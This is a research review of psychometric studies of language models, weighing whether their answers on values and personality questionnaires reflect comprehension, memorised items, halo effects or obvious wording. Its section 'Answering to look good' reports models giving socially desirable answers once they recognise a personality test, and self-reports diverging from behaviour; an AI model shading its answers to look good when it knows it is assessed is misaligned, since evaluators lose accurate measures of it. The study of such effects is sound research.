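These models are from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Many of the prompts that produced a poor map still got the average ranking of the values about right, with kindness near the top and power near the bottom. A model can therefore rank values much as people do without giving coherent answers about how the values relate.

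The prompt with one value, which Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor, asked the model to answer as a person who is, for example, "obeying all rules and laws". The wording came from a different questionnaire. In five of the six models, the ratings were highest for the anchored value and fell off smoothly toward the opposite side of the circle, roughly like a sine wave. This is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose that a model anchored at angle $a$ rates the value at angle $\phi$ as $\cos(\phi - a)$, and that the anchors are spread evenly around the circle. Then the covariance of two values is

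$$\text{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\phi_i - \phi_j)$$

and each value has a variance of ½, so the correlation is exactly the cosine that the idealised theory predicts.

The model therefore needs information about how well each of the other 18 values fits the one in the prompt. The prompt doesn't contain this information, so the result is decent evidence that the models have learned how values relate. It is no evidence that they hold values themselves, since the fit was poor when the prompt named no person. The 300 runs at temperature 0 also contained only about 38 different prompts (19 anchors in two versions of the questionnaire), so the effective sample was much smaller than 300.

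The wording of the items may also account for much of the circle. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* used the same questionnaire without any respondents, human or artificial. Ordinary embeddings capture opposition poorly, so the researchers subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each one. The adjusted embeddings add up to zero, so some pairs must come out as opposites, but not necessarily the pairs that the theory predicts. The resulting similarities explained 55% of the variance in the human similarities between value dimensions, and the map resembled the human one. This map is the baseline that a circle from a model's answers has to beat. The two studies used different measures of fit, so their figures don't show whether it does, but anyone with both datasets could make the comparison.

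The test on text that models write freely is weaker. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared morals that people and models had drawn from stories, and used two models to label which of ten Schwartz values each moral expressed. GPT-4o assigned no value to 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the model-written ones, while Gemini assigned none to 4.8% and 0.1%. Models apparently write morals that are easier to label, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the annotator. Counting values doesn't test Schwartz's circle, because that requires checking which values appear together and which exclude each other. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) comes closer, finding that the directions that represent ten values inside a model form clusters that fit Schwartz's theory.

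### Predicting nine questionnaires from twenty answers

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test of twelve model versions, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from seven developers. 816 Chinese participants had completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine other scales, on stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, risk perception and attitudes to the future. Each model received a participant's 20 Big Five answers and had to role-play that person on every item of the other nine scales.

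The main analysis did not ask how well the models predicted each person. The team correlated the scales in the model's answers, did the same in the human answers, and regressed the first set of correlations on the second:

$$r^{\text{model}} = c + k\,r^{\text{human}}$$

$R^2$ measures how closely the model's pattern of correlations matches the human pattern, and the slope $k$ measures how much stronger the model's correlations are. Gemini 2.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.92 and a slope of 1.42. Across all the models, $R^2$ exceeded 0.88 and the slope exceeded 1. Liu and colleagues call this structural amplification, because the models' correlations have the same signs as people's but are further from zero.

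The result was stable. Gemini's slope was 1.41 when the researchers shuffled the 20 input items and 1.42 when they asked for one target item at a time. The second check matters more, because a model answering one target item at a time can't simply match its earlier answers. The slope was also 1.41 when they left out the Big Five and looked only at relations among the nine target scales.

Liu and colleagues compared the language models with a baseline built from text similarity. A smaller model scored how relevant each Big Five item was to each target item, and the baseline used these scores as weights to predict the target answers. The baseline had an $R^2$ of 0.52 and a slope of 0.99, so wording explained part of the human pattern but much less than the language models did. The language models performed nearly as well as algorithms trained on the participants' own data, such as linear regression,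 although they were given none of the target answers.

The team then examined the reasoning that some models wrote out before answering. The models typically began by summarising the person, for instance as sensitive and prone to worry, and then answered from the summary. To find out which information mattered, the researchers had other models read each reasoning trace and list the Big Five items it relied on. They compared these lists with the weights of a regression trained on the human data:

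| Comparison with the human-trained weights | Five factors | Twenty items |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' reasoning | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Text-similarity baseline | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The models drew on the right traits but gave the wrong weights to the individual items within them, which Liu and colleagues interpret as reasoning from concepts. The low item-level figure counts against the models less than it seems to, because four items that measure the same trait are largely interchangeable, and a regression can divide the weight among them almost arbitrarily. The factor-level figure is also weaker support than it appears, since each comparison involves only five numbers and the text baseline already reaches 0.79.

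The summaries worked nearly as well as the original answers. Claude's slope was 1.62 with the 20 answers, 1.54 with only the summary and 1.65 with both. Adding the summary to the answers improved predictions only slightly. Claude's average correlation with people's actual scores rose from 0.442 to 0.445, and the largest gain, for DeepSeek, was from 0.376 to 0.402. Liu and colleagues argue from this improvement that the summaries contain "emergent, second-order information", which is too strong because a model writes the summary from the same 20 answers. The summary can make existing information easier to use, but it can't contain new facts about the person.

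Liu and colleagues conclude that language models have "genuine psychological reasoning capabilities rather than mere semantic pattern matching". The comparison with text similarity supports their claim that this is more than semantic pattern matching, at least for the kind of similarity they measured. Whether it is genuine psychological reasoning depends partly on how they explain the amplification.

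### Does amplification come from filtering out noise?

People answer questionnaires imperfectly. They misread items, lose concentration or happen to be in a bad mood, and these random errors weaken the observed correlations. If two scales have reliabilities $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$, the shares of their variance that are free of random error, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

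Measurement error weakens the observed correlation between two scales. Dividing that correlation by the square root of the product of the scales' reliabilities corrects for this. Suppose two scales correlate 0.40 in people and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. The corrected correlation is 0.40/√0.56 = 0.53. If the line relating model correlations to human correlations has a slope of 1.42 and an intercept of zero, a model would produce a correlation of 0.57, close to the corrected figure.

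Liu and colleagues therefore propose that models answer like an idealised participant who makes no random errors. When they corrected the human correlations for unreliability, using Cronbach's alpha, the slopes fell to around 1.0. When they instead removed participants who had answered quickly, the correlations among the remaining 309 people were about 1.08 times as strong as those in the full sample. This increase was in the predicted direction but accounted for only a small part of the gap.

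However, this correction accounts only for error in the human answers. The models' answers were not perfectly reliable either, with a mean alpha of 0.87 compared with 0.75 in people. A rough calculation from these averages that corrects for both gives a slope of 1.42 × 0.75/0.87 = 1.22. Random error in human answers may therefore explain about half of Gemini's amplification, but probably not all of it.

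There is also a simpler explanation, which does not require the model to filter anything. Suppose that an ordinary linear regression predicts people's stress $Y$ from their Big Five scores, and let $R$ be the correlation between predicted and actual stress. The predictions $\hat Y$ have the same covariance with each trait $X$ as the real scores do, but their standard deviation is only $R$ times as large. Therefore

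$$\text{corr}(\hat Y, X) = \frac{\text{corr}(Y, X)}{R}$$

If $R$ is 0.70, every correlation between stress and a Big Five trait is 1.43 times as strong in the predictions as in the data. A regression amplifies correlations about as much as Gemini does, without understanding stress. Liu and colleagues' own experiment shows this, because when they added random noise to a linear regression's predictions, the slope was 1.55 with the least noise and 1.12 with the most.

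They present this experiment as support for noise filtering. But the regression also leaves out real differences between people. Of two equally neurotic people, one may be far more stressed because she has just lost her job. The 20 personality answers don't show this, so the regression and the language model both give the two people much the same stress score. Reliability correction should not remove such differences, because they aren't errors. Models with more amplification also predicted people's actual scores better ($R^2$ = 0.95 across models), but this fits the loss of real differences as well as it fits noise filtering, because a model that used the 20 answers inconsistently would have both weaker correlations and worse predictions.

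Amplification is poor evidence for comprehension, because any consistent rule for predicting answers from a few traits can produce it. The high $R^2$ is more informative, because a consistent rule with the wrong weights would not reproduce the human pattern.

### A baseline with no language model

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items about attitudes to organisational change, engagement and work performance. They asked 37 models to answer as 100 of these employees. Unlike Liu's models, these received no questionnaire answers, only a profile with details such as age, education, managerial role and how much change the person's organisation was going through.

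The researchers combined five comparisons with the human data into a similarity score from 0 to 1: the distribution of answers, the correlations between items, reliability, differences between groups, and one indirect effect (explained below). They also scored a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that uses no language. It records how often people choose each answer to each item, converts the answers to positions on a normal curve, and estimates the correlations among those positions. It then generates random respondents with the same correlations and converts their positions back into answers. The most relevant version used only data from the 163 employees whom the models had not been asked to imitate.

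| Source of the answers | Overall score | Item correlations | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The best model only equalled the copula, and the other 36 scored lower. Luck partly explains even the best model's rank. It matched the indirect effect almost perfectly, while the real answers of the same 100 people scored only 0.71 on that component. With 37 models in the test, one was fairly likely to come close by chance.

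Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė infer that most of the models' success comes from the structure of the questionnaires and not from understanding of the subject. They are right that the score can't establish understanding, since a method that understands nothing can get the same score, but this doesn't show that the models lack understanding. The researchers gave the copula the human correlations between items, which are a large part of what the test measures, whereas the models had to supply them. When they gave the copula the profiles that the models received, its score hardly changed, so the profiles probably contain little information about how the items correlate. A model that gets the correlations roughly right must have obtained them elsewhere, whether from understanding, memory or the wording.

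### Relations that are too strong, or shouldn't be there

The models' errors are better evidence of how well they comprehend the questionnaires than the overall score is. The original Lithuanian study tested whether positive attitudes to change make employees more engaged, and whether engagement in turn improves performance. Psychologists calculate this indirect effect by multiplying the strengths of the two effects, which were 0.42 and 0.39 in the human data, giving 0.16. All but one of the 37 models produced a positive indirect effect, but the median indirect effect was 0.42, more than twice the human value.

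Random error in the human answers can't explain this. The three total scores have alphas of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.72. Recalculating the two steps after correcting all the correlations with these alphas raises the human indirect effect only from 0.16 to about 0.21.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven indirect effects that were not significant in people. Four of them were significant in the models' pooled answers. Pooling makes significance easier to reach because it combines thousands of artificial respondents, and some of the effects may be real but too small to detect in 263 people. But individual models, with only 100 respondents each, still produced a median of two significant effects. Filtering out noise would multiply existing correlations but leave those at zero unchanged, so spurious relations are evidence against noise filtering as the full explanation.

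The models also tended to merge constructs that people keep apart. By a standard criterion, 67% of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were too strongly related to count as distinct, compared with 33% in people. On the work-engagement scale, the factor loadings of 10 of the 37 models matched the human ones no better than shuffled loadings could. One suggested explanation is that a model reads a profile as describing a generally good employee and answers every favourable item accordingly. A general tendency to agree is a less likely cause, because answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should, in all 31 models that the researchers checked.

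In another of the study's tests, the researchers trained a regression on each model's answers and used it to predict the performance ratings of real employees. For 20 of the 37 models, this worked worse than guessing the average, while for four it worked as well as a regression trained on people's answers, which explained 28% of the variance. The poor results probably understate how well the models reproduce the relations between constructs, because the models' answers were also about half a point lower on the scale than people's, on average. A regression can learn the right relations from such answers and still predict the wrong level.

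Theories also predict differences between groups, and here the models did rather well. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one field of a profile and left the rest alone:

| Changed field | Average shift in model answers (human standard deviations) | Average difference between the groups in people |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial role | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44, from only 15 people with secondary education |
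| Gender | 0.06 | No significant difference |

Changing the managerial role shifted the models' answers strongly, while changing gender hardly shifted them. This matches the human data, where role matters but gender doesn't. If the models answered from crude stereotypes about men and women, the gender shift should have been larger. But the swap doesn't cleanly isolate one trait. Zhang and Ma point out that a model told that someone is 65 may also infer that the person is retired and in poorer health. Similarly, a model told that someone is a manager may also infer a higher income and a different kind of job.

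### A rule that good things go together

A respondent can get many relations right by knowing only which traits are desirable. They might guess, for example, that resilient people are conscientious and that anxious people procrastinate. Psychologists call such a general impression a halo. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) measured how much of these relations a halo explains.

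They trained two small open models on the answers of 15,775 people to 30 Big Five items, giving each person's trait scores to the model as numbers instead of describing them in words. They then created 1,000 artificial respondents, who also answered questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination that had not been part of the training. For each questionnaire, the researchers compared its five correlations with the Big Five traits to the published ones. The halo baseline simply assigns +1 to openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and −1 to neuroticism, and reverses all the signs for procrastination. Applying it to the published correlations gives the last column:

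| Questionnaire | Match between model and published correlations | Match between halo and published correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Grit | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Self-esteem | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Leadership | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Procrastination | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The halo also predicts the correct sign for the most important trait in all four questionnaires, so agreement in sign alone is very weak evidence of comprehension. A baseline using only the item text averaged 0.35, so halo is a more serious alternative explanation to comprehension here than word similarity is.

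The individual correlations show the halo effect. In the published research, openness is almost unrelated to procrastination (0.03), but in the model's answers the correlation was −0.38. For agreeableness, the published figure was −0.12 and the model's was again −0.38. Filtering out noise wouldn't turn a correlation of 0.03 into one of −0.38, just as it wouldn't produce the spurious effects in the Lithuanian study.

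Milano and Marocco also used all five traits together to predict each questionnaire, which largely removes what the traits have in common. In every trained version of the models, conscientiousness was the main predictor of grit, and extraversion was the main predictor of leadership. So the models had learned a more specific distinction than good versus bad. However, these are the easiest cases, because grit is close to conscientiousness in content and the leadership items are largely about assertiveness, which is part of extraversion. The results were less clear for self-esteem and procrastination, where the overlap is less obvious.

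*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports a much larger test of Chiron, a model that infers people's psychological scores from their social-media posts, essays or survey answers. Its developers compared 150 relations among 60 constructs with median correlations from published studies. The two sets correlated at 0.81 to 0.82, and their signs agreed in 91 to 93% of cases. This test also needs a halo baseline for the same 150 relations, to show how much of the agreement requires more than telling good from bad. Liu and colleagues' study would benefit from one too, because most of their nine scales concern how well someone is coping.

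### Recall, stereotypes and mistaken theories

A model may also be copying published correlations, such as the one between neuroticism and stress. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the narrower possibility that the models had memorised the questionnaire by asking them to recite the Lithuanian items. Even the model with the best recall came close to the exact wording for only 4.7% of the items, and recall was unrelated to the similarity scores. Memorisation of the questionnaire is therefore unlikely, but the models could still be reproducing the published finding that engaged employees perform better.

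But recalling such a finding isn't enough to pass the test. Liu and colleagues' prompts contained only items and answers. To use the published relation between neuroticism and stress, the model had to recognise that "You have frequent mood swings" relates to neuroticism and that another item relates to stress, then turn the relation into a plausible rating. This involves recognising and applying the constructs, even if the model learned how they relate from a journal. The recall explanation therefore counts against the idea that the model worked out the relations, but less against the idea that it understands the constructs.

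Stereotypes are harder to separate from understanding because they are often right. Most people who have never read a psychology paper would guess that worriers feel stressed. The useful cases are those in which the obvious guess is wrong, such as the relation between openness and procrastination. Zhang and Ma's study includes another useful case, the relation between perceived risk and benefit. People tend to judge risky things as less beneficial, but the digital twins from one model, Qwen 2.5 Max, rated them as more beneficial. This makes some sense, since investors expect higher returns for higher risks, but a model that had learned how people perceive risk should have produced a negative correlation.

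If a model's answers don't show a predicted relation under one prompt, that is weak evidence that the model misunderstands the questionnaire. The theory itself may be wrong, so human data from the same questionnaire are a better standard than a textbook. The measurement may also be too unreliable to show the relation. In Lin's example, a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.40, so its observed correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. Lin also warns that correlations between a model's personality scores and other measures can change with the model, prompt or task.

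It would be more revealing to test the opposite case, in which a theory predicts a strong relation but people's answers consistently show a weak one. If a model's answers fit the theory better than people's do, the model is probably drawing on what psychologists have written. If its answers match the weak relation, it must have picked up something about people that the theory leaves out, though its training text could also have included reports of the failed prediction.

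New questionnaires would address recall more directly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest writing twelve subscales from scratch, so that neither the items nor their correlations could have appeared in the training data. Researchers should record the models' predictions before collecting any human answers, as Hommel and Arslan did with SurveyBot3000. At least some of the constructs should be new too, because a new anxiety scale will correlate with stress much as the old ones do.

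Researchers could control for the halo by choosing pairs of constructs for which it predicts the wrong sign. Suppose they find 40 such pairs with no constructs in common. A model that relies entirely on the halo would get every sign wrong, and one that guesses would get 20 right on average. Guessing would get 30 or more right only about 0.1% of the time, so a score of 30 would be good evidence that the model's answers reflect specific information about the constructs. Finding 40 pairs may be difficult, since many psychological scales measure something that is plainly good or bad to have.

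Researchers can test for disposition by relating questionnaire scores to behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire designed for language models and correlated each model's self-description with human ratings of its responses to other prompts. The study corrected the correlations for the unreliability of the ratings, so that noise alone would not look like a gap between self-report and behaviour. It used human ratings as the main standard because language-model judges might share the biases of the models they were judging.

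## Memorised questionnaires and items that reveal what they measure

Most of the questionnaires in these studies are public, so a model may have learned during training which items belong together. It may also need little understanding to answer a questionnaire it has never seen, because many items practically name the construct they measure. Anyone who has read a definition of agreeableness can guess that "has a forgiving nature" measures it. A model that relies on memory or obvious wording will give coherent answers, but it may fail when the construct appears in an unfamiliar form.

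### What models remember of four questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires. These were the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), which covers ten of Schwartz's values, a questionnaire on moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty, and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Each model did five tasks:

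- **Reconstruction:** write out an item, given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's version and the original.
- **Hidden keyword:** supply the most informative word of an item after the researchers had removed it.
- **Construct:** choose which of the questionnaire's constructs an item measures. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's assignments that are right with the share of each construct's items that it finds, and 1 is perfect.
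- **Scoring:** give the number of points for each answer option, reversing the order where necessary.
- **Target score:** choose the answer that earns a given score.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | GLM-4 32B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.32, a generic definition of the construct |
| Hidden keyword (correct) | 39% | 79% | 26% | None |
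| Construct (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.20, guessing among five constructs |
| Scoring (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 1.60–1.94, guessing |
| Target score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.73–2.17, guessing |

On average, the models' reconstructions were no closer to the real items than a generic definition of the construct was, so the typical model could not recite these questionnaires. GPT-5 did much better, especially on the BFI-44, where an automated grader gave its versions 5.74 out of 6 for similarity to the originals. Its versions of the moral questionnaire's items scored only 2.12.

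Some individual figures are unreliable because the similarity scores leave out refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 on the moral questionnaire, but it refused 97% of the time, so the score is based on three replies. The task also depends on item numbers. A model that remembered every item but not the order would do badly, so a low score is weak evidence that a model has never seen the questionnaire.

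Hidden keywords avoid the numbering problem, but models can guess some of them. One PVQ-40 item describes someone who wants "to be rich" and then mentions "a lot of money and expensive things". If the hidden word were "rich", it would be easy to guess from the rest of the item. BFI-44 items such as "is talkative" contain no such clues. Even models near the bottom of the ranking recovered about 41% of the PVQ-40 keywords, compared with 16% on the BFI-44. GPT-5 recovered 84% of the BFI-44 keywords, which is strong evidence that it has memorised much of that questionnaire.

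### Does matching items to constructs require memory?

Nearly all the models matched items to constructs almost perfectly. Han and colleagues count this as a form of memorisation, but a model that understood "is talkative" would assign it to extraversion without having seen the questionnaire. A model can also work out an item's score from its meaning, because the prompt names the construct and includes an instruction to reverse-score where the item requires it.

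Some results fit comprehension better than recall. On the Short Dark Triad, GLM-4 32B recovered only 17% of the hidden keywords, and its reconstructions were barely closer to the originals than a generic definition was. Yet it assigned every item to the right trait. On the BFI-44, Qwen3-14B's reconstructions fell below the baseline, but it made no scoring errors.

This doesn't rule out memorisation. The training text may have listed "is talkative" under extraversion often enough for a model to link the two, even if it can't reproduce the questionnaire. Newly written items or altered versions of familiar ones would be a better test. For example, adding "when there is something to gain from it" to "has a forgiving nature" keeps the original wording, but the item no longer indicates much agreeableness. A model that relied on the memorised link would probably score both versions alike.

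### Items that name their construct

The items' obvious wording, rather than memory, could explain much of this success. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used a small embedding model to compare the text similarity of questionnaire items and construct definitions. The closest definition was the right one for 77 to 81% of the items, so random guessing is too lenient a baseline for the matching task.

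They then rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 to make the constructs less obvious while keeping the same scoring direction. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Eight open models answered both versions. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in a model's answers the constructs explain:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar x_c - \bar x)^2}{\sum_c \sum_j (x_{cj} - \bar x)^2}$$

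Here $x_{cj}$ is the model's score on item $j$ of construct $c$, $\bar x_c$ is its average over that construct's $n_c$ items, and $\bar x$ is its average over all items. If a model gave the same score to all items of a construct but different scores to different constructs, $\eta^2$ would be 1. Grouping the items at random gives an $\eta^2$ of 0.09 on the BFI-44 and 0.23 on the PVQ-40.

| | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten |
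|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the embedding model matched correctly | 77.3% | 47.7% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Language models' recognition of constructs (F1) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Consistency ($\eta^2$) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Consistency fell in all eight models on the BFI-44 but in only five on the PVQ-40, where the average change could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Obvious wording therefore seems to account for a good part of the consistency on the personality questionnaire, but the evidence is weaker for the values questionnaire.

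The recognition results are stronger evidence of comprehension. Models answered yes or no to whether an item measured a given construct, and always answering yes would give an F1 of about 0.33 on the BFI-44. The models still reached 0.68 on items the researchers had rewritten for the experiment. Memory of a published list can't directly explain that score, but the embedding model still matched nearly half the rewritten items, so some wording cues remained.

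Recognition also fell less than consistency. The models kept about two thirds of their original advantage over the always-yes baseline in recognising BFI-44 constructs, but only a little over a third of their original advantage over random grouping in consistency. Failure to recognise the constructs may therefore explain only part of the fall in consistency.

### Does hiding the cues change what an item measures?

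The rewritten items may be worse measures of the same constructs. A talkative person may not keep a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say, so the new item depends on more than talkativeness. This would lower consistency even in a respondent who understood every item. If rewriting lowered each item's factor loading from 0.7 to 0.5, the correlation between two items, which is the product of their loadings, would fall from 0.49 to 0.25.

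Some of the new items are also harder for a language model to apply to itself. For example, one replaces a general statement about liking order with "Every jar in their kitchen has a label".

Song and colleagues used only models to check that the constructs had become harder to recognise, and no people answered the rewritten items. The models' profiles on the original and rewritten items were fairly similar, with average rank correlations of 0.65 for traits and 0.72 for values. But this can't establish that the rewritten items still measure the same constructs, because the experiment was meant to find out whether models answer on the basis of those constructs.

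Giving both versions to the same people would largely answer the objection. If the rewritten items still measure extraversion, people's scores on the two versions should correlate close to 1 after correction for measurement error. The drop in people's consistency would also show how much of the models' drop to expect from the new wording alone. Persona prompting could test comprehension without asking the model to describe itself. If the prompt described a reserved person without using trait words, a model that understood extraversion should give that person low scores on both versions, even if some items, such as one that mentions a kitchen, don't apply to the model itself.

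Another comparison in the study partly avoids this problem. It used four pairs of models, each a plain text predictor and the same model after instruction tuning, the training that turns it into an assistant. Tuning raised $\eta^2$ from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original PVQ-40 but left it at 0.45 on the rewritten version. Both models in a pair answered the same rewritten items, so lower item quality can't by itself explain why tuning raised consistency only on the originals, though it could have made an improvement on the rewritten items harder to detect. The evidence is thin with only four pairs, and the BFI-44 showed no consistent pattern.

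### Questionnaire profiles and replies to users

If a model's questionnaire scores reflected its own values, the same values should show in its conversations. Song and colleagues tested this with Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions and dilemmas from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, each with five possible replies. In the dataset's original validation, 681 people rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and filled in short values and personality questionnaires. A reply counted as expressing a value or trait if people who scored higher on that value or trait tended to rate the reply as closer to their own thinking (a correlation of at least 0.30).

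The researchers did not ask the models to write anything. They calculated how likely each model was to produce each of the replies. For each question $q$, they averaged the log-probabilities of the $n_{cq}$ replies that express construct $c$. They then averaged the results over the $N_c$ questions that have at least one such reply:

$$L_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{q}\frac{1}{n_{cq}}\sum_{i}\log P(i \mid q)$$

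Here $i$ stands for a single reply. This gives a ranking of the constructs for each model, which they compared with the ranking from its questionnaire answers:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation, 8 models |
|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and the shorter PVQ-21 | 0.74 |
| BFI-44 and the shorter BFI-10 | 0.77 |
| Replies and PVQ-40 | 0.31 |
| Replies and PVQ-21 | 0.28 |
| Replies and BFI-44 | 0.26 |
| Replies and BFI-10 | 0.11 |

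Scores from two questionnaires on the same constructs agree well, but neither set agrees much with the replies. The constructs also explain no more of the variation in reply probabilities than random grouping would. This is evidence against reading questionnaire scores as measures of dispositions, though the measure based on replies also has problems.

One is reply length. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its words and word fragments, so longer replies tend to get lower scores whatever values they express. When the researchers used the average instead of the sum, agreement with the PVQ-40 dropped from 0.31 to −0.04. The gap between the two methods remained, but the level of agreement on values depends on the scoring rule.

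The link between replies and constructs is also noisy. Each reply had about 46 raters, and with so few, two unrelated variables will correlate at 0.30 or higher about 2% of the time. There were 7,800 combinations of reply and construct, so chance could have produced up to about 170 of the 514 links in the dataset. This may be one reason models almost never recognised which construct a reply expressed (average F1 = 0.09). A dilemma about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend is linked to agreeableness only because agreeable people preferred a certain answer. Nobody has tested whether people could recognise that link.

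The researchers checked whether people's questionnaire answers are related to how they rate replies. They identified the links using four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. People gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profile, for both values and traits (p = 0.001). The effect was small, with partial correlations of 0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits. These are correlations with single ratings, which are noisy, so whole profiles might agree much better, but most participants had rated too few dilemmas to calculate that.

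As a result, there is no human figure to compare with the models' correlation of 0.3. If people's questionnaire and reply profiles also correlated at about 0.3, the models would not be unusual. For the Big Five, even people's ratings of the replies did not group clearly by trait, so the lack of grouping in the models' probabilities means little. It is stronger evidence in the case of values, where people's ratings did show some grouping.

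When models were asked to answer as a man, a woman, a young person or a left-wing voter, among others, the changes in their PVQ-40 answers mostly resembled real differences between groups in a European survey (average cosine 0.60), but the changes in their reply probabilities did not (−0.03). The models have apparently learned something about how such groups answer values questionnaires, which is modest evidence of comprehension. But they didn't apply it when replying to someone's problem, at least as this measure captures it.

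### Answering to look good

Instruction tuning raised questionnaire scores on benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding scores from the models' replies rose in seven and fell in five. This may be because tuned models have learned to give flattering answers when they recognise a questionnaire.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that models that are now old gave more socially desirable answers when they saw more items at once. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches and varied the batch size. When the batch grew from one item to twenty, GPT-4's conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change was 1.2 human standard deviations. Given five items, GPT-4,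 Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its scores about as much as showing it five items.

Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on remembering their exact wording. The average shift was 0.76 points when all items were worded forward and 0.37 when all were reversed. A tendency to agree would push these two versions in opposite directions, so averaging them should roughly cancel it, leaving a shift of about 0.57 points toward desirable answers.

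Reversed items can't detect this bias, because on an ordinary agreeableness scale a model that always gives the flattering answer looks the same as a very agreeable respondent. To tell the two apart, a questionnaire needs items where the highly agreeable answer is unflattering, such as the invented item "Let other people take advantage of me". A very agreeable respondent might agree with this, but a model that always gives the flattering answer would disagree.

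Newer evidence on whether models choose flattering answers is mixed. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 in people. But its extraversion score of 3.10 was close to the human average of 3.18. A model that always chose the flattering answer should have scored higher on extraversion too.

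In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four older OpenAI models to answer four health questionnaires as a random member of the public, presenting the items either one at a time or all together. In 14 of 16 comparisons, presenting the items together produced healthier answers. For instance, GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

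O'Malley cautiously interprets this as social desirability and acknowledges that a longer prompt could have other effects. A simpler possibility is that seeing a whole screening questionnaire gives a model a better idea of how an ordinary person would answer it. All 14 shifts moved the models closer to the human average on the questionnaire concerned, which is about 3 for depression. The two exceptions were both on alcohol use, where the models already scored slightly below average on single items. This simpler explanation doesn't work well for GPT-4's personality scores, which moved away from typical human averages when it saw more items.

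### New items, scenarios and other languages

Writing new items can address memorisation, but the new items can be just as transparent as old ones. For example, "enjoys meeting strangers" still points to extraversion. New items also don't make self-descriptions accurate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used 300 new items about how models behave, and scores correlated only 0.09 on average with human ratings of the models' responses. *The Personality Illusion* also reports a dissociation between self-reports and behaviour. These results are evidence against using the questionnaires to measure disposition, but only weak evidence about whether models understand them.

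Scenarios make the construct less obvious because the respondent has to choose what to do in a particular situation, but they may not measure the same thing as direct statements. The 300 new items included 20 statements and five scenarios for each of 12 tendencies, such as refusing too many requests. The 25 models' rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on the scenarios for the same tendency (average correlation −0.07). Five scenarios may be too few for a reliable score, but researchers still need to check scenarios against people's answers, as with rewritten items, before assuming that they measure the same thing as questionnaire items.

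Questionnaires in little-used languages reduce the risk of verbatim recall, and even the best of the 37 models in the Lithuanian study came close to the wording of only 4.7% of the items. Han and colleagues tested only English items, so their results don't show how much recall falls in other languages. But translation preserves an item's meaning, so a model that can process Lithuanian can still link an item about being talkative to extraversion, and may draw on what it learned about the English version. A poor result would also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect a poor grasp of the language rather than of the construct.

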